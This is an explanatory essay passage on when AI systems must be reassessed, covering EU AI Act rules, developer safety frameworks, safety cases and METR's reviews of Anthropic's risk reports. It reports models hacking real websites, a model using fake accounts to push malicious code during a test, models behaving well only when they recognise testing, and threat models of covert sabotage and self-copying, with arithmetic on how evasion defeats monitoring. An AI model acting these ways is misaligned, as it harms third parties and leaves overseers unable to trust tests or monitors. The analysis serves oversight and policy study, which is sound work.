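The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

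If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, a provider might document that its screening software will retrain every month and that its error rates will stay within stated limits. Retraining that keeps to those limits needs no new assessment, but the provider would need one if it started selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss. If another company makes a substantial modification, that company takes on the provider's duties.

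For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider does the assessment itself, so it decides whether a change is substantial and then whether the changed system passes. Market authorities can challenge either decision, but usually only after the system is in use.

The Act also requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. This could reveal a change in the system's surroundings even when the software has stayed the same, as was the case with the veterans' model. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within 15 days.

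The Act's rules on human oversight are weaker because they set no minimum share of a system's errors that overseers must catch. Providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the evidence suggests that awareness is a poor substitute for a minimum standard. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, faulty advice misled doctors despite their 20 hours of training on AI.

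These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, the Act does not yet oblige anyone to reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, although medical devices remain subject to the EU's separate device rules. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason not to update an old system, even when an update would make it safer.

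### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules require providers of models with *systemic risk* to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

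They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Under the code, a company gives the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. Possible grounds include further training, access to new tools, more computing power at run time, or a serious incident.

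For its most capable models, a company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Like the ten-year reviews of nuclear plants, the six-month deadline helps with slow changes that wouldn't trigger an update on their own. But the company judges whether its model has changed, and standard tests can miss some changes, such as emergent misalignment.

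Customers who fine-tune a model have lighter duties. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Qi and colleagues weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning them with a tiny fraction of that computing power. A customer can therefore undo part of a model's safety training without any duty under these rules to reassess the model.

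Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

### What triggers a new assessment at the leading developers

Before these laws, leading developers wrote voluntary frameworks for deciding when to retest their models. Early versions based the timing on *effective compute*, the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Later versions rely more on the company's judgement.

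| Developer | Early trigger | Later rule | Fixed interval in the later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Effective compute grows fourfold, or three months of other improvements (2023); six months from 2024 | A risk report on the company's models as a whole (February 2026) | Three to six months |
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles (2023) | A new or updated product could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover (April 2025) | None |
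| Google DeepMind | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | A model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better (September 2025) | None |

If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the compute triggers alone would require a new test about every 3.6 months at OpenAI, 7 months at Anthropic and 9 months at Google DeepMind. The other early triggers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could require one after only three months. An outsider who knew the compute figures could check whether a company had kept to its compute trigger, but could not easily check whether an improvement was "material".

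The later rules do cover changes that a compute trigger misses. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights, and running it as a new kind of agent. None of these requires more training by OpenAI, and each could invalidate an old safety argument. A framework could keep both kinds of trigger, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped the numerical one.

Anthropic also changed what happens after a bad result. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards. Under version 3, if a reassessment finds high risk, the company publishes a report and decides what to do, with no response fixed in advance. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this version for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei,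 Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues more generally that the company can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful competitors might overtake it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updates to the company's danger thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on it, Mowshowitz finds the new wording on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He worries that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways it could help someone develop weapons. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a model is about to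 cross the threshold.

When EDF asked for a higher limit at Hunterston B, the reactor stayed off and a regulator could refuse the request. Anthropic sets and revises its own thresholds, and its models stay in use while it does so. Its revisions therefore lack the two features that made EDF's change look like maintenance rather than drift, though that doesn't make any particular revision wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, supports part of the new approach. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favoured regular assessments of a whole company over assessments of one model at release. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic's August report covered an internal system, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than anything the company had released. A rule that applied only at release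 would not have covered Model 2.

### Safety cases for models that keep changing

Some researchers want to build reassessment into the safety case itself. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose four reusable patterns of argument. The "continuous evolution" pattern is meant for systems that developers repeatedly update and redeploy. It links safety claims to measurements from the running system and to records of who approved what, so that new results lead to a new version of the safety case.

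Their scheme uses three tools. A *builder* helps the developer write the safety case and updates it after every round of design or testing. A *validator* lets a government body or an accredited outsider check that the evidence is genuine and complete. A *registry* stores approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed.

A government office might assess contract bids with an AI system like the one in the paper's case study. The system's language model comes from a supplier, who may update it without notice. The safety case might claim that the system ranks bids no worse than human assessors, based on a test with 200 past bids. Under the pattern, a new model version or a fall in a live measurement would put that claim in doubt. The office would then repeat the test on the same 200 bids, record the result and have someone approve the new version. If nobody tells the office about an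 update, only the live measurement can reveal it, so the office needs people to score some of the new bids regularly.

Lee and colleagues think classical safety cases fit AI badly because engineers normally specify what a system should do before they build it, while AI developers find out what a model can do only after training. Feakins and colleagues, writing from a safety engineering perspective in March 2026, think AI developers have adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as only one step. Frontier safety cases, by contrast, tend to start when the model is finished, and one influential proposal limits the safety argument to a set "deployment window".

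They also find problems in how the arguments are built. One published example gives evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. Another proposal splits the safety case into separate parts, including one for the first stage of training, even though a decision at one stage can create or remove a hazard at another. Hilton and colleagues seem to treat arguments about a company's working culture as relevant mainly to weak systems, while Feakins and colleagues think such arguments matter more as systems become more powerful.

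AI researchers usually justify safety cases by pointing to their record in aviation and nuclear power. The three critics' most basic objection is that developers can't rely on that record if they don't use those industries' methods. The record is also thin, as one of the critics, Ibrahim Habli, has written elsewhere.

As a remedy, they propose identifying hazards early and letting them shape development, for instance by changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. This would give a safety case more evidence than good test results alone. But nobody can yet calculate how much filtering a data set reduces the risk from a model, the way an engineer can calculate how much a thicker blade strengthens an engine. The developer still has to test the finished model, so weaknesses in the tests would remain a problem even for this better kind of safety case.

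### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind that a developer has published. Its section on misalignment considers eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, or copying itself to outside computers. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts:

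- misalignment that it already knows about;
- unknown misalignment that is *pervasive*, meaning that it appears across a wide range of situations;
- unknown misalignment that is *context-dependent*, appearing only in particular conditions.

For each part,

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models probably can't do much harm covertly. Anthropic cites evidence that they are bad at reasoning without leaving traces, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when they are unlikely to be caught. If that is right, a record with no signs of sabotage is good evidence that there was no sabotage. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

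A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model has to make 20 separate attempts to cause serious harm, and monitoring has a 20% chance of detecting each one. The chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. If the monitoring software stays the same but the model gets better at hiding, the chance per attempt might drop to 1%. The chance of detecting at least one would then be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It would fall further if a more capable model needed fewer attempts.

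Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on October 20, 2026. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

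The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They made no new measurements, so their agreement is a second opinion on Anthropic's argument. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

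Mowshowitz gives a reason to doubt the monitoring. In Anthropic's testing, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It had missed real misbehaviour in an environment it controlled, though this doesn't show that it would miss a long campaign of sabotage.

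Anthropic concedes part of METR's criticism in its own report. It lists as limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find than expected. Anthropic says its separate claims imply a "very low" risk, but it raised the overall rating to "low" because it had become less certain of them. The company and its reviewers therefore gave the same rating, but METR had much less faith in the parts of the argument that would still apply to a stronger model.

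### Why arguments from limited capability expire

A claim that a model is too weak to do serious harm is likely to stop being true sooner than most other safety claims, because developers are working to make models more capable. Suppose a catastrophic scheme would take 160 hours of skilled work and current models can reliably manage 20. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every four months, they will reach 160 hours in three doublings, and the claim will hold for only a year.

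Anthropic issues its risk reports up to six months apart, and each covers events up to about a month before publication, so the information in one report can be seven months old when the next appears. In this example, models could manage about 67 hours by then, and the new report would still arrive in time. But if the tests had been too easy and the models could really manage 80 hours at the start, the argument would expire after four months, before anyone was due to check it.

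Underestimates of this kind are a real possibility. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

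Anthropic's claims about automated AI research show how quickly a safety argument can weaken. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this. Models already had the highest possible scores on most of the relevant tests, and Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

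In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The same week, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quoted a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Broadly, that means AI has made research twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. Within nine months, Anthropic had gone from calling this risk very low to warning investors that the threshold might be close.

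When a capability argument no longer holds, the developer needs another argument that its models are safe. It could argue that monitoring would stop a misaligned model, or that training has made the model trustworthy. METR found these parts of Anthropic's case less convincing, and the growth in capability that invalidates the old argument also makes monitoring harder. A developer that wants to rely on either argument next year has to gather the evidence while its models are still too weak to defeat the tests.

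A reassessment rule can also state in advance which models a safety argument covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic argued for applying its assessment of Opus 4 to later models within a defined scope. Such a limit makes clear when the argument no longer applies, provided that someone can still measure whether a new model falls within the limit.

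### When models recognise a test

Behavioural tests are also limited because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The 2026 update of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with over 100 contributors, lists it among the tendencies that have become a major challenge to safety testing in practice (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

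Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary tasks but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see harm in only 1 of every 100,000 tests. To rule out a real rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 300,000 clean trials instead of 30,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Testers seldom know what share of tests a model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

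The effect is worst for the models that testers most need to catch. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and such a model would pass the test only 10% of the time if it did not realise it was being tested. A pass should then lower the tester's estimate to about 0.5%. But a misaligned model that recognises the test 90% of the time, and behaves well whenever it does, will pass 91% of the time. A pass then lowers the estimate only to 4.6%.

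In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness, in which a model detects signs that it is being tested, might weaken the company's assessment of the model's alignment. In August, Anthropic held that awareness only partly undermines such assessments, but listed as a limitation that awareness may be more common than it believes. The company also has methods for checking a model's internal activity for signs of this awareness. Mowshowitz finds these methods somewhat reassuring, but thinks awareness could undermine the assessments much more than Anthropic allows, especially if a model is dangerous.

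A dispute between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they were more aware of being tested.

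Better scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict them. Researchers could run the newer models on versions of the exercise that look more and less like tests, or suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. If misbehaviour returned, awareness of being tested would be the more likely explanation. Awareness could also make the results look worse, since a model that thinks the situation isn't real may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

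Records from ordinary use are less prone to this problem, because the model is less likely to behave as if it is being tested. They also more closely resemble the work the guarantee covers. But a developer can collect them only after people start using the model, and they include only harm somebody noticed.

### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviewers are now getting closer to such records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. It also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). METR's October reviewers had signed up before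 this announcement and worked under the older, narrower terms.

As METR has gained more access, it has had to leave more out of what it publishes. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which drew on a single document. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what it had left out. Its judgement was better informed than in the October review, but readers are less able to check it.

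METR also needs Anthropic's consent for access and, unlike Britain's nuclear regulator, can't keep a system switched off. If METR concluded that an Anthropic model posed a high risk, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic would decide what to do next.
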